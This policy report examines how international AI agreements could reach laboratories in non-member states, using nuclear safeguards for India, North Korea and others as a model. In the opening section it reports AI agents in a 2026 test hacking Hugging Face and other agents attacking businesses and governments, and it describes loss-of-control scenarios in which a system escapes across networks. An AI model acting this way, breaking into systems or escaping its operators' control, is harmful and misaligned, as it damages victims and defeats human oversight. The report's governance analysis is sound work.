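# Safeguards for AI research in countries outside an international agreement

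## Why AI research in non-member countries matters, and which agreements exist

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) bind only the states that join them. A laboratory in a country that never joined, or has since left, is subject only to its own government's rules, but a serious failure there can harm people in countries with much stricter rules. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear technology after 1945, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from that history.

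In this report, a member is a state that has joined a given agreement, and a non-member is one that has not joined or has left. Membership depends on the agreement, so the United States and China can be non-members just as a small state can. An outside programme is AI research or development in a non-member country, whether the state or a company runs it. Safeguards are measures by which an external body checks that a state uses a technology only as agreed, though in AI the word also covers the safety rules themselves. Verification means finding out whether a state is keeping to what it agreed. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

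### Why restraint at home is not enough

During an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No rule about how Hugging Face develops its own AI would have prevented this, because the agents were someone else's. In September, after the episode, a United Nations scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the campaign group Future of Life Institute. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that other agents have tried to break into businesses and governments, sometimes successfully.

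Theft is a separate risk from accidents. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the monitoring and usage limits that the developer had built around it. A careful country with poor security can therefore end up supplying models to a careless one. Publishing a model's parameters has a similar effect but involves no crime. Anyone can download and run the resulting open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

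Loss of control, in which a system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot reliably correct or stop it, is more disputed. Researchers disagree about how likely and how near it is, and *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) noted differing views among Norwegian specialists. *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (WAM, 2026) reported that the UN panel published a brief on the subject in September 2026. If such a system did escape, it would spread over ordinary computer networks, and the safety record of the country it reached would make little difference.

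Restraint may also be risky. A state that slows its own research could lose the lead to a less careful rival, and then still face the danger but have less influence over it. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes President Donald Trump expressing this fear in September 2026: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." ("Super intelligence" is his administration's official name for AI in general.) He added that there would probably be no second place.

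That argument applies to very few states. Görgen (2026) observes in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* that a handful of companies from two countries hold the computing infrastructure and the frontier models. Norway has no lead to lose by being careful, yet it remains exposed to whatever the leaders do. The United States and China do risk their lead by showing restraint, and each can justify carrying on by claiming that the other is less careful, though they cannot both be right.

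### Four kinds of outsider

States stay outside agreements for different reasons, and a measure that moves one of them may do nothing to another, or harden it.

A rival leading country has an AI programme strong enough to matter and expects to lose an advantage by joining the agreement. Small rewards and penalties are unlikely to change its mind, because it hopes to gain much more by being first. It might agree to restrain its programme if the other leading country did the same, but it would need a way to check that the other country was doing so.

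An objector refuses the rules because it thinks they are unfair or illegitimate. The classic case is India, which refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Görgen, a Brazilian policy official, makes a similar complaint about AI, warning that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would manage the transition for "the members of the club" and leave other countries to deal with the consequences. Gabriel Accascina, formerly of the UN Development Programme, points to a US export-control suspension in mid-2026 that took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department authorised its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. European officials publicly objected to depending on such decisions. Giving an objector a vote,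 a share of the benefits or a different status might resolve its grievance, while pressure can confirm it.

Some governments would accept the rules but could not apply them because they lack evaluators who can test a frontier model, laws that cover data centres, or the money for either. Accascina notes that Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the laboratories, and asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. Training, shared testing tools and staff would be useful to states without this capacity. Threatening them would achieve little, but neglecting them is also risky, since a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could move there.

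A country that hides its AI research may well have signed the agreement. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections while running secret nuclear facilities alongside its declared ones. Getting such a country to sign, or offering it rewards, doesn't solve the problem unless someone can find the hidden sites.

Real countries fit more than one of these descriptions. The United States is a rival leader, but its president also spoke as an objector at the UN in September 2026, when he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He objected on grounds of sovereignty, while Görgen objects to unequal power, so a concession that satisfied one would probably not satisfy the other.

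### Chips and compute

Most ideas for applying safeguards to AI programmes outside an agreement rely on the fact that training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers get this compute by running very large numbers of specialised processors, called AI chips, together in data centres for weeks or months. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so an outside country needs either imports or an advanced industry of its own. The United States already uses this dependence on imports when it restricts chip exports. The number of chips and the electricity they use also make a large training project hard to hide.

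Rule-makers can also measure compute. Görgen describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for mandatory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold. But controlling chips helps mainly before a dangerous model exists, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, and copying one costs almost nothing.

### What nuclear safeguards cover

Uranium and plutonium play a comparable part in nuclear weapons, because a bomb programme needs them and inspectors can weigh them. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on this. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their arsenals and promised to pursue disarmament. Every other member renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection in exchange for protected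 access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The inspecting body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the UN system. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces it to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Governments founded the agency in 1957 to both promote and control atomic energy. Before then, exporters did the checking. A country that sold a reactor or uranium required the buyer to declare a peaceful purpose, and some sellers sent their own inspectors. The agency gradually took over these arrangements. Its first practical case, in 1959, was a Japanese research reactor with Canadian fuel. Safeguards therefore began as a condition of supply, about a decade before the treaty made them a general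 duty, and a state that refused to sign a general agreement might still accept inspection of something it wanted to buy.

*Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the routine. The state measures its nuclear material and reports the quantities. Inspectors then check the report on site by examining the facility's design, reading its operating records and taking samples for analysis. They leave seals and cameras to reveal any tampering between visits. The purpose is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material in good time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. The agency has little power to punish. Its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council, as it has done with Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, and the Council decides on sanctions or force.

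What inspectors may examine depends on the agreement. Item-specific safeguards cover only listed items, such as one reactor, its fuel and the equipment supplied with it. The first version, from 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal output. By 1968 the agency had added larger reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. States outside the NPT still have this type of safeguards. Inspectors can check a listed reactor but have no right to inspect an unlisted plant next door.

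Comprehensive safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. Article III of the NPT obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept them, although four such members had not brought an agreement into force by November 2024. In practice, safeguards gave assurance only about what a state declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned how much Iraq had left out of its declaration.

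In response, the IAEA approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of nuclear equipment, and mines. This lets the agency look for undeclared activities. NTI counts 142 states with a protocol in force by September 2024.

The five recognised nuclear powers are subject to even lighter safeguards. Each chooses which facilities to offer for inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) selects from those. Under an AI agreement that followed this pattern, the countries with the most advanced AI would face the least inspection.

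An item-specific agreement for AI would cover one data centre or one shipment of chips, and a comprehensive one would cover all the AI compute on a state's territory. An equivalent of the Additional Protocol would let inspectors search for data centres the state had not declared. None of these arrangements exists. Accascina finds no multilateral body with technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and no shared infrastructure for reporting incidents across borders.

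### The AI frameworks of late 2026

The nearest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can also sign it. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a state that ratifies it must apply its existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to every stage of an AI system's life. People significantly affected by an AI system must be able to learn about it and challenge its decisions. The state must also keep assessing risks and impacts, and its authorities should have the power to ban or suspend certain applications.

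Little of this affects frontier laboratories. Private companies build most frontier systems, and each state chooses whether and how to apply the obligations to them. Norway has declared that it will apply them and the European Union will do so through its own AI Act, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". Article 3 exempts national security, as well as research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell found that officials broadly resisted prescriptive rules on research because they feared stifling innovation.

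The negotiators accepted a weaker text partly to get outside countries to join. US officials said they could sign only if duties for the private sector were optional, and Canada, Japan and Britain backed them. The European Commission and many EU governments also preferred wide participation to an ambitious treaty with few signatories. On national security, however, the US argued unsuccessfully for broader coverage, partly because states such as China would then have had to accept limits on their security services to join.

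The concessions have so far produced signatures but almost no legal commitment. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, one ratification (by the European Union, in May 2026) and no date of entry into force. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one.

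The US framework is domestic. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company undertakes to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as intended) during training and deployment, and to have an internal team make sure the controls work. An external auditor assesses the controls, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

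The Accord applies more directly to frontier research than the European convention does because it covers training, but it is voluntary. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit notes that it contains no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they will use. It is also an agreement between one government and companies in that country. Other states have no role in it and no way to check whether the companies comply.

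Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the main commitments. Developers are to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and open confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories are to strengthen early warning of serious incidents.

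None of this is enforceable. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Call, but the United States did not, although its Treasury secretary attended the meeting that produced it. An American company can thus join an agreement that its government has not joined, but no state then backs the company's promise. Global News counts Japan among the endorsers. Japan took part in the meeting, but it is not on the list from the Canadian prime minister's office, which NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reproduces.

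In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded a different institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Görgen presents it as a multilateral approach to AI governance from the viewpoint of the Global South, and so as an answer to the objector's complaint about Western clubs. He mentions no inspections or safety duties for its members. WAICO may well attract states that would never join a US-led forum, but China's membership alone doesn't assure other countries that a Chinese laboratory is working safely.

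Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, but it has the least control over AI laboratories. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a first global assessment in July 2026 and the brief on loss of control in September. The panel supplies evidence and has no authority over developers. On the day of the September brief, Finland and Norway launched an appeal, published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) urges companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared the proposed body to the IAEA.

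The appeal creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). None of the 22 leaders who backed it at the launch came from the United States, China, Britain or France, and Trump rejected international control the next day. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had welcomed the appeal, and on 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

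| Framework | In | Notable absentees | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, among them the US, Britain, Japan, Canada, Norway and the EU | China, India, Russia | Binding on states that ratify, once in force; only the EU has ratified |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (owner of xAI), with the US president | All other governments; developers based elsewhere | Voluntary |
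| Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway; ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | US, China, Google, Meta | Non-binding |
| WAICO | China and 28 other countries | US | Cooperation body; Görgen mentions no safety duties |
| Finland–Norway appeal | 22 leaders at launch, among them those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa | US, China, Britain | Non-binding |
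| UN scientific panel | Serves the whole UN membership | None | Advisory |

Nothing in the table combines binding duties, authority over frontier research and the membership of both leading countries. The United States and China have also begun a dialogue on AI, but it has produced no safety agreement. Every state is therefore outside some arrangement that matters to it. Norway has signed the convention and the Paris Call, helped to launch the September appeal, and promised to hold private developers to the convention's principles. It still has no right to inspect a data centre in another country, and no government has committed to letting it do so.

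## India's nuclear programme under partial international inspection

India never joined the NPT, but IAEA inspectors now have access to most of the power reactors it had running or under construction in 2006. India wanted foreign uranium and reactors, and exporting countries agreed to sell them if it opened its civilian plants to inspection. It kept its nuclear weapons and did not let inspectors into the plants that serve them.

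### The objection to the treaty and the price of staying out

India first tested a nuclear weapon in 1974, after the NPT's 1967 cut-off for recognised nuclear powers. It could therefore have joined the treaty only by renouncing nuclear weapons while the five recognised powers kept theirs. Indian governments have called this discriminatory for decades. Mukherjee (2008) restated the position in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, even while asking exporters for an exception, saying that India was committed to the "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination of nuclear weapons".

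India's complaint that the treaty creates two classes of membership is correct. It doesn't fully explain India's refusal to sign, because many states with the same complaint signed anyway, and India had a nuclear-armed neighbour in China. A fairer treaty might have answered the complaint, but India might still have wanted a deterrent.

Staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricted India's access to nuclear trade. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. In 1992 the group limited trade to NPT members, as Kumar (2026) recounts in *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?* According to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales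 to India* (2008), the embargo had lasted 34 years by the time the group considered lifting it.

The embargo had gaps. India already had four imported reactors, at Tarapur and in Rajasthan, under item-specific safeguards. Carlson and colleagues explain that under such agreements the duty of peaceful use attaches to the supplied item. Inspectors confirm that the fuel is still at the reactor and look for signs that the operator has put undeclared uranium in or around the core to make plutonium. Missing fuel and undeclared uranium would each count as diversion.

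### The deal of 2005 to 2008

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that their countries would resume civil nuclear trade. The United States agreed to change its own laws and to persuade other nuclear exporters to allow the trade. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and adopt an Additional Protocol. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, to countries that lacked it. India's Ministry of External Affairs wrote in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006) that both governments had agreed that the purpose "was not to constrain India's strategic programme", meaning its weapons programme.

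The ministry published the separation plan the following March. According to the plan, separation was awkward because India's weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". India alone therefore decided which facilities to open to inspection, based on whether inspection would harm national security. It also excluded any facility in a larger military hub, even one that normally did no military work.

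The plan offered 14 of India's 22 conventional power reactors, operating or under construction, for inspection in stages up to 2014. This would raise the inspected share of the 22 reactors' capacity from 19% to 65%. The concession was smaller than this increase suggests, because six of the 14 were imported and four of those were already under safeguards. The new element was the eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each.

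| Part of the programme | Open to inspectors | Closed to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional power reactors | 14, of which 6 imported | 8, all Indian-built |
| Fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use | Future ones, if India labels them civilian | The test reactor and the prototype at Kalpakkam |
| Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel | One at Tarapur, while it handles safeguarded fuel | The others |
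| Enrichment plants | None | All |
| Heavy water plants | None | All, though India labels three civilian |

India also listed nine research institutes as civilian, including a cancer hospital and a mathematics institute, but noted that they were irrelevant to safeguards. The Congressional Research Service (2006) told Congress that counting facilities was a poor test because some types pose a much greater weapons risk than others. It added that US law and international practice required comprehensive safeguards as assurance that trade would not help a weapons programme, and that the Bush administration was asking Congress to accept less than that.

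The exporters were harder to persuade than Congress. The NSG decides by consensus, and its first meeting on the subject, in August 2008, ended without agreement. It adopted the exception when it met again on 6 September. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had openly opposed the deal.

The waiver (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008) allows the group's members to sell nuclear items to India for peaceful use in facilities under IAEA safeguards. Their existing restrictions on sensitive exports still apply. The group "noted" India's promises, including its halt to nuclear testing, as voluntary steps. The waiver does not automatically end trade if India tests again. The members agreed to meet if any of them thought circumstances required it, and then to act under their ordinary guidelines.

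### What inspectors may and may not see

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) covers facilities that India chooses to list, imported items that come with a safeguards condition, and nuclear material that either of these produces. The list was empty when India signed. India did not have to file its declaration of civilian facilities until it decided conditions were right, so it could wait for trade to open before placing any plants under inspection. It added facilities in batches from 2009, and the last two of the promised reactors were due to be added by the end of 2014.

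Inspectors can carry out the agency's usual checks of design, records and nuclear material inside a listed plant. The limit on routine inspections depends on how much material the plant holds or could produce, measured in "effective kilograms", which weight material by its usefulness for weapons. A reactor with up to one effective kilogram gets no routine inspections, one with between 55 and 60 gets at most twelve a year, and one with more than 60 is open to inspectors at all times. Inspectors can also make special inspections when a report or an unforeseen event makes one necessary.

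The agency has none of these powers over an unlisted plant unless the plant is handling safeguarded material. It must not interfere with India's use of anything the country developed independently of the agreement. Inspectors may have to study sensitive designs on Indian premises, and the agency is allowed to publish little of what it learns. If it suspects a breach, it must let India explain before drawing conclusions. Its Board can then demand a remedy and, if India fails to provide one, use the agency's ordinary penalties, which include asking for the return of supplied items.

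India has no general right to withdraw a listed facility from inspection. In this respect the agreement is stricter than the NPT, which North Korea left in 2003. Inspection ends only when India and the agency both determine that the facility is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. However, the preamble notes that India may take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stops arriving. The agreement does not define these measures, so a supply cut could lead to a dispute about whether India may withdraw a reactor from inspection.

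The Additional Protocol came into force in July 2014, five years after India signed it, and adds very little. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol and will safeguard two more nuclear power reactors* (2014), India seems to have accepted one new reporting duty, on large exports of uranium and thorium to states without nuclear weapons, compared with 30 in the model text. India Environment Portal's *India more open to n-inspections* mentions two practical benefits: multiple-entry visas for inspectors and free communication for the agency's monitoring devices.

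The Arms Control Law blog post *India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything?* (2014) quotes a leaked American cable about the negotiations. IAEA staff had drafted a fuller text, but the Indian side removed much of it, and the staff felt they had wasted their time. A senior IAEA official conceded that some would call the result a "Mickey Mouse" protocol, but defended it as a step towards bringing India into the system. The post also discusses a suspected enrichment plant near Mysore that India had never declared. This broke no rule in India, though it would be a serious violation in a country under comprehensive safeguards.

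One reader commented on the post that critics were applying the wrong standard. The reader argued that the model protocol is meant to find secret activities in states that have promised to have none, so searching for them makes no sense in a state that openly keeps part of its programme outside inspection. This is a fair defence of the protocol's drafters, but it also means that no stronger protocol could have provided assurance about the whole country while inspection remained partial.

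### What India gained

India's first gain was access to uranium. Kumar describes agreements that gave India access to large deposits in Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan, and notes that governments that had opposed or doubted the waiver later signed agreements too. France and Russia concluded agreements before the United States did. India also gained international standing, and Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream".

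The promised foreign reactors were slower to arrive. Early agreements included at least six projects, one of them a French plant of more than 9 gigawatts at Jaitapur, and local protests soon followed. Foreign manufacturers also worried about their liability for accidents. In 2014 the government wanted 17 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. By August 2026 India had 24 reactors with a capacity of 8.78 gigawatts, according to IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). That is nearly three times the 2006 capacity but about half the target for 2024. That summer the government was still trying to attract foreign manufacturers, with a cap on supplier liability and draft rules for private operators, according to NDTV Profit's *India Proposes New Rules To Open Nuclear Sector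 To Private, Foreign Firms*.

### Did the deal help India's weapons programme?

Critics argued that supplying India with nuclear fuel would indirectly help it make weapons. India has limited uranium of its own. If its inspected reactors run on imported fuel, it can use more domestic uranium in uninspected reactors, where it may make plutonium for weapons. Its arsenal could then grow faster than before even if inspectors accounted for all the imported fuel.

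There is good evidence that India had the means. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that the eight closed power reactors could produce about 1,250 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year, and the prototype breeder up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. There is also some evidence of intent. In 2006 a journalist asked Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, whether the country needed more plutonium than its two military research reactors produced. He said yes, and that it would come "[n]ot from civilian reactors, but from power reactors", meaning those left off the civilian list.

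But these figures describe what the reactors could make, and nobody outside India can inspect the reactors to see what they have made. The argument also assumes that a shortage of uranium was limiting the weapons programme. If the limit was reprocessing capacity, or how many warheads India wanted, imported fuel would have made less difference.

Defenders of the deal can point to the plants it opened to inspection. The Indian analyst Rajiv counts 13 working reactors and eight other facilities under safeguards, with a fourteenth reactor in long-term shutdown. If the panel's estimate is scaled by capacity, the eight Indian-built reactors that came under inspection could have produced over 900 kilograms of plutonium a year, which India can no longer use for weapons. This is a real restriction, but the reactors outside inspection could still produce more plutonium than a modest arsenal would need.

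The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also credits India with tightening its export controls and matching its control lists to international ones. The deal explains only part of this, since India passed its main export control law in May 2005, two months before the joint announcement. Still, India has committed to following the NSG's guidelines without being a member, and the group's chair consults it when they change. For other countries, tighter Indian export controls may matter more than the inspection of one more reactor, because they reduce the chance that India will supply another country's weapons programme.

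The other main criticism was that the waiver rewarded India for refusing to join the treaty. Non-nuclear members had given up weapons and accepted full inspection to get the trade that India now received on easier terms. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The leaked cable recorded a more specific fear, that the weak protocol would set a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil.

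India's path would be hard to copy. It waited more than three decades, had a huge potential market for reactors, and had an American president willing to press other governments on its behalf. A small state thinking of leaving the NPT could expect neither advantage. The waiver may therefore have done little to encourage other states to leave, but it strengthened the complaint about discrimination, because an exception for one large country is also unequal treatment.

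### Pakistan and Israel

Pakistan and Israel, also outside the NPT, each accept item-specific safeguards on a few facilities but keep their weapons-related plants closed to inspectors. Pakistan's inspected facilities include power reactors from China. Israel allows inspection of a small American-supplied research reactor but not of its much larger reactor at Dimona. A United Nations background paper (2025) traces efforts since the late 1980s by the IAEA's General Conference, where all its members meet, to get safeguards on all of Israel's facilities, which Israel has not accepted.

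For 2024, the IAEA reached the same conclusion about India, Pakistan and Israel, and that conclusion covered only the items under safeguards. India therefore did not get its waiver simply by accepting inspection, since Pakistan also accepts inspection and has no waiver. The same offer might not persuade Israel, which has no nuclear power stations to fuel.

### Could a country open only its civilian AI?

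A government outside an AI agreement might propose a similar bargain. It would list its commercial data centres and let inspectors check the chips and training runs there, but keep its military sites closed. In return, it would get imported chips. This may be the most that a state unwilling to let foreigners examine its defences would accept. The inspections could also cover a lot of important research, because private companies build most frontier systems.

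The government would still decide which sites inspectors could visit, as India did. It could declare a company's data centre military once the company won a defence contract, and defence ministries are likely to want the most capable models. Imported chips would have the same indirect effect as imported uranium, since a country that used them for commercial work could move its other chips to sites closed to inspectors. Chip exporters would also have less influence after a sale than uranium suppliers do, because a chip keeps working for years after delivery, while a reactor regularly needs new fuel.

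India's power reactors, like AI chips, can serve both civilian and military purposes, but changing a reactor's purpose takes physical work. The operator has to move fuel or insert uranium, which cameras and seals can reveal. A data centre can switch from a commercial job to a military one in minutes, using the same chips in the same racks, and the military users can be anywhere with a network connection. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were computing as well as how many there were, but companies and armed forces both want to keep that work secret. India lets inspectors study sensitive designs on site without taking them away, and a similar arrangement might help with training records and code.

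Copying is a harder problem. Nuclear inspectors compare the material that should be in a plant with the material that is there, and treat a shortfall as a warning. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors could account for every chip and file in a civilian data centre without knowing that a military one was running the same model.

The India agreement has detailed rules for civilian material that enters a closed or shared plant, and they show what AI inspectors would lack:

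- Safeguards follow the material into later generations, so plutonium made from safeguarded uranium is also under safeguards. An AI agreement could likewise cover every modified version of an inspected model, but inspectors would depend on the military to report that it had one.
- A shared reprocessing plant works in "campaigns", the periods between two wash-outs of its equipment, and inspectors can follow the safeguarded fuel through one campaign. Operators could wipe a data centre's storage between jobs, but a wipe cannot show that nobody made a copy beforehand.
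- If safeguarded material supplies at least 30% of the fissionable isotopes in a blend, and blending enriches the rest, the whole blend stays under safeguards. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how much of one AI model is in another, for example when developers train a new model on an older one's answers.

Physical separation would avoid some of these difficulties. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) reports that India may reprocess American-origin fuel only in two new purpose-built plants, under safeguards. A country could similarly train its civilian models in dedicated data centres with no outside network connection. This would make remote military use much harder, although an employee could still carry a model out on a drive. Companies need networks to serve customers, so the method suits training better than everyday use.

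Nuclear inspectors try to keep civilian material out of weapons, but an AI agreement might not need to stop every transfer from civilian to military use. If its aim is to prevent accidents and loss of control, it could let the armed forces have a model once the developers had tested it under inspection. A tested model is probably safer in military hands than an untested one, though retraining could undo some of its protections.

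Any such rule would still not cover the models that a military trains for itself. India's uninspected plants endanger other countries mainly if India decides to use the weapons they supply or sells the technology, but a dangerous AI system could escape from an uninspected data centre without anyone deciding to release it.

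## North Korea and Iran under incentives, sanctions and force

India negotiated from outside the NPT, whereas North Korea and Iran had joined as states without nuclear weapons, so they had to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards. When they fell short of their obligations, other governments offered fuel, reactors, trade and security promises, imposed sanctions, and bombed Iran's nuclear plants. North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Iran remains a member, but inspectors have been unable to account for its enriched uranium since June 2025.

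### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. The following month it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. The rods came from a small reactor at Yongbyon, and North Korea processed them in an unfinished reprocessing plant nearby.

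Inspectors could test this account because reprocessing separates used fuel into plutonium and radioactive waste, and the isotopes in the two should match. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), its director general, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that they did not. The mismatch indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown the inspectors. The samples also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

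To find out, inspectors needed samples of the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. Inspectors had already visited one of them, which their hosts had described as a single-storey building. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, now hidden by landscaping. At the other site, workers had covered the store with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

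On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection of both sites. It had never before used this power at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and that a US–South Korean exercise had put the country in a state of "semi-war". Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, but argued that a state could not exempt a site from inspection by putting army equipment on it. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

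The inspectors had found serious faults in the declaration within months of starting work. They could not resolve these faults without North Korea's consent, and it was up to other governments to get it.

### The Agreed Framework

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, and began talks with the United States. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors take the samples they wanted, destroying much of the evidence about earlier reprocessing. The Pentagon prepared plans to strike Yongbyon, but North Korea could have answered by shelling Seoul. Former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June and helped reopen negotiations, and the two governments signed a deal on 21 October.

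Under the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994), North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and later dismantle them. The United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less useful for making weapons, and supply heavy oil until the first was ready. According to the consortium, KEDO, North Korea froze its small working reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and its reprocessing plant.

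| Promise | Due | Position at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Two light-water reactors, about 2,000 megawatts in total | 2003 | Early construction |
| 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year | First delivery within three months | Deliveries from 1995, often late; suspended |
| Lower barriers to trade and investment | Within three months | Small changes in 1995, larger ones only in 2000 |
| Liaison offices in both capitals | After technical talks | None open |
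| Freeze of the plutonium facilities, under IAEA monitoring | Within one month | In place for eight years, then reversed |
| Full account of past plutonium | Before delivery of key reactor components | Never given |

The negotiators arranged the steps so that neither side had to trust the other very far. The consortium would first finish a significant part of the reactor project. North Korea would then explain its past plutonium, and after that the consortium would deliver the key nuclear components. Dismantling would come only when the new reactors were complete. Any delay in construction therefore delayed the inspections and the dismantling. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that by November 2002 most estimates put completion well beyond 2010.

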